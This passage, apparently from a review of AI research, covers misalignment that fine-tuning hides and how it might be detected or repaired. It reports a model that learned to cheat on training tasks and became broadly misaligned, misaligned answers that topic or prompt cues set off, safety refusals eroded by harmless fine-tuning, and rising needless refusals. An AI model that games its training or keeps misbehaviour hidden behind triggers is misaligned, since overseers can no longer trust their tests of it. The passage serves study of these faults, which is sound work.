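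Dubiński and colleagues also cite an example closer to a commercial training process. A model trained by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic learned to cheat on its training tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

### Finding the cues

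A developer who knows which data caused a fault can write test prompts that resemble that data, but someone repairing a downloaded model may not have it. The cue that triggers the fault can also be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

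Some cues are even harder to predict. Inoculation prompting adds to the training prompts an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model won't repeat it elsewhere. In one test, the bad behaviour returned when the prompt contained that instruction, and also when it contained some instructions that meant the opposite.

Training on the model's own answers reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers under such an instruction. When the instruction reappeared in testing, the share of its answers to general questions that were misaligned was 11.6 per cent if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6 per cent if another model had written them.

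Measuring a model's activations might reveal a hidden fault even without the cue that triggers it. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. One feature responds to text by morally dubious characters, and strengthening it makes GPT-4o misbehave. This feature became much more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found that, with the same proportion of insecure code in training, models misbehaved when prompts contained coding cues, which suggests that the feature can reveal something that ordinary questions miss. However, Wang and colleagues identified the feature by studying models that misbehaved openly, and a different fault might involve features that nobody knows to monitor.

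### A lost skill or a misread task

Lost abilities raise the same question in reverse. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning can change this inference more than it changes the model's ability to do each task. Tang, Hua and colleagues use a similar idea to analyse their own method. They write the probability of an answer as

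P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, task) × P(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over the tasks the model might infer.

Suppose a model treats an arithmetic question as arithmetic 95 per cent of the time. When it does, it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise it is always wrong, so it scores 85.5 per cent. After fine-tuning on nutrition questions, it treats the same question as arithmetic only 10 per cent of the time. Its arithmetic is as good as before, so it still gets 90 per cent of those attempts right, but its overall score falls to 9 per cent.

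If training has hidden an ability instead of removing it, a prompt that makes the task clearer should restore it. InstructGPT's score on DROP recovered when the prompt contained solved examples, and most of the drop in investment warnings disappeared when Han told the Korean models how long their answers should be. Recovery shows that the ability is still there, but a failed prompt is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because another prompt might work.

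### A refusal signal overridden near the output

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for what remained of a model's refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. For a version already trained on about 10,000 examples of refusal, the share rose from 0 to 59.6 per cent.

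The training used a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the rate at which Lin and colleagues saw severe forgetting. The first model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 68.6 to 55.0.

The researchers examined the version with the extra refusal training using a logit lens, which shows what a model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer:

1. Run the model on a harmful request, and take its activations after each layer at the position where the reply begins.
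2. Apply the model's final output step to these activations to get a score for every token.
3. Subtract the highest score among tokens that typically begin a helpful answer from the highest score among tokens that typically begin a refusal.

Before the harmless fine-tuning, refusal tokens scored higher than helpful openings in the late layers. Afterwards, their scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for helpful openings rose earlier and higher. The model still computed a signal in favour of refusing, but a stronger one outweighed it.

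Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying them after the last layer restored 96.9 per cent of the original margin in favour of refusal, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer is mainly responsible for the change. The experiment can't show this, because the activations after the last layer almost entirely determine the next token, so copying them would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage had occurred.

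Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the refusals are to small weight changes, provides more specific evidence. In one weight matrix in the last layer, the largest sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. But Chhabra and colleagues, studying a different model, traced most of a weakened refusal signal to earlier layers, so the layers involved may vary between models.

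Refusals also came back quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful requests answered down to zero, and after 5,000 harmless examples, it took 50. General benchmark scores, which would not reveal over-correction, mostly held steady, but one Llama model's score on yes-or-no questions fell by 10.6 points.

Even without more training, starting each reply with an apology reduced the share from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with about 10,000 refusal examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in a version with 256. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still recognises harmful requests. This is weak evidence because a reply that begins with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whatever the request. Starting replies to harmless requests with the same apology would show how much the model still distinguishes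 harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Filtering the weight changes

Some methods try to recover lost abilities by editing a fine-tuned model. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, start from the idea that fine-tuning makes a few strong, useful changes to each weight matrix and many weak, random ones. They remove the weak changes as follows:

1. Subtract the original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the change.
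2. Write the change as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of two vectors, as in the simplest form of LoRA. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value.
3. Use the median strength to estimate how strong a random pattern would be, and set a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median.
4. Discard every pattern below the threshold, add up the rest, and add the result to the original matrix.

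Suppose the strengths are 12, 5, 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The median is 1.0 and the threshold is 2.86, so the procedure keeps only the first two patterns. It needs no training data and takes minutes on one GPU for models of the size tested.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, separately on each of seven tasks and ran nine general benchmarks on each resulting model. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. In the worst case, training the Qwen model on medical questions lowered its school mathematics score from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent.

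The table compares their method with averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

| Measure | Filtering | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the damage repaired | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Share of incidental improvements kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Target-task score, relative to the fine-tuned model | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The first row doesn't establish that the weak patterns caused the damage, because averaging, which shrinks strong and weak patterns alike, repaired almost as much, and the difference is within the stated margins of error. In the worst case, averaging recovered slightly more of the lost mathematics score than filtering did (92.3 per cent against 87.6 per cent). Filtering had a clearer advantage in keeping improvements on tests unrelated to the training.

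The last row may also overstate how much filtering preserves, because it compares whole scores rather than gains. If fine-tuning raised a score from 70 to 80 and filtering left it at 77.8, the model would keep 97.3 per cent of its score but only 78 per cent of its gain.

Filtering also moved refusal rates back towards their original levels. Training the Qwen model on questions about Wikipedia articles had raised needless refusals from 2.8 to 15.6 per cent, and filtering reduced them to 4.0. The same training had raised refusals of harmful requests from 97 to 100 per cent, and filtering returned them to 97. The original behaviour was mostly good in this case. After a repair, filtering could bring back the fault, because the original weights contain it.

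### Generating a correction for each model

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and add a small network beside them. The method works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune several copies of a base model on different subjects. For each copy, train a side network on labelled examples of general tasks. It reads the model's activations and adds a correction just before the output layer.
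2. Train a gate in each side network to apply the correction to general prompts and switch it off for prompts on the copy's own subject.
3. Run the base model and each copy on 150 general prompts and record the average difference in activations at each layer. This is the copy's fingerprint.
4. Train another network, the hypernetwork, to generate the weights of a suitable side network from a fingerprint.
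5. For a newly fine-tuned model, compute its fingerprint and let the hypernetwork generate its side network.

The last step takes under a minute on one GPU and needs no examples from the new model's subject. The side network adds about 0.13 per cent to the number of weights.

In the main test, the researchers trained a hypernetwork on nine subjects and applied it to models fine-tuned on three others, using both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The corrected models reached 93.4 per cent of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5 per cent of the fine-tuned models' score on their own subjects. Based on the published scores, the fine-tuned models were already at about 82 per cent of the base score before the correction, so HyperRepair closed about 62 per cent of the gap.

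Some of that improvement is probably new learning. The side networks trained on labelled examples, mostly from the benchmarks' own training sets, and some corrected models outscored the base model. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the base Qwen model scored 51.4, the version fine-tuned on reading comprehension scored 59.9, and the corrected version scored 70.4. The points added by the correction can't be a recovered ability, because the fine-tuned version already outscored the base model.

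The three Llama models recovered very little on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They averaged 28.3 before the correction and 31.7 after it, compared with 64.0 for the base model. Random guessing among the four answers would score 25.

A further comparison on the Qwen models supports this reading. Individual corrections raised the average general score by about 7 points. When every model instead received the same side network, regardless of its fingerprint, the average was 2.24 points lower, so roughly two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on what each model had forgotten.

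### Letting the original model answer last

Tang, Hua and colleagues give the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which writes the final reply. They leave both models unchanged and prompt the original model to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

The researchers tested 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models in mathematics, programming and nutrition. Fine-tuning had lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. Much of this drop came from two tests of the nutrition models, which each showed a loss of about 76 points. The average loss on the other nine tests was 23.7 points. The nutrition models had learned to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. When a meal was described in another language, they usually answered in the wrong language, and they often gave nutrient estimates for messages that had nothing to do with food.

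| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Original, shown the fine-tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Instruction following (mathematics models) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Programming | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Questions in conversation (programming models) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replying in the user's language (nutrition models) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Noticing that a message is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

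Across all tests, the method recovered 94.2 per cent of the lost general ability and kept 92.0 per cent of what fine-tuning had added. It has to run two models for every request, but it doesn't require access to their weights.

To check whether a second attempt would have been enough, the researchers gave the fine-tuned nutrition models their own answers. The models then identified messages unrelated to food only 17.9 per cent of the time, less often than before. Giving the original models their own answers did not improve their nutrition estimates in English. The general ability therefore came from the original models, and the method doesn't show that the fine-tuned models still had it.

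This arrangement is risky for a repair because the original model, which has the fault, writes the final reply. If the repaired model correctly keeps its answer when a user objects, the original model receives both the objection and that answer, and may still give in to the user.

### What a recovered ability proves

Restoring a model's original weights can't show whether fine-tuning hid an ability or removed it. If fine-tuning had erased every trace of Portuguese, restoring those weights would still bring it back in full. Spectral Unforgetting has a similar problem, because it adds part of the fine-tuning change to the original weights. Its success shows that one set of weights can support most of the new skill and most of the old abilities. Much of the damage was therefore avoidable, but the fine-tuned model may still have lost those abilities.

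If an ability returns when the prompt changes, that is better evidence that it survived than relearning from a few examples, provided the new prompt doesn't supply the answer. Relearning is harder to interpret. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, ten safety examples restored refusals. This would be good evidence that the ability survived if a similar model that had never learned to refuse needed several hundred examples. If that model also needed only ten, the result would show only that refusal is easy to learn.

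A developer could use the same comparison to check a repair, by training the repaired model and a similar model that never had the fault on a few bad examples. If the fault appeared sooner in the repaired model, the repair had probably hidden some of it. If it appeared equally fast in both, a hidden fault would be less likely, though a prompt with the right cue might still expose one.
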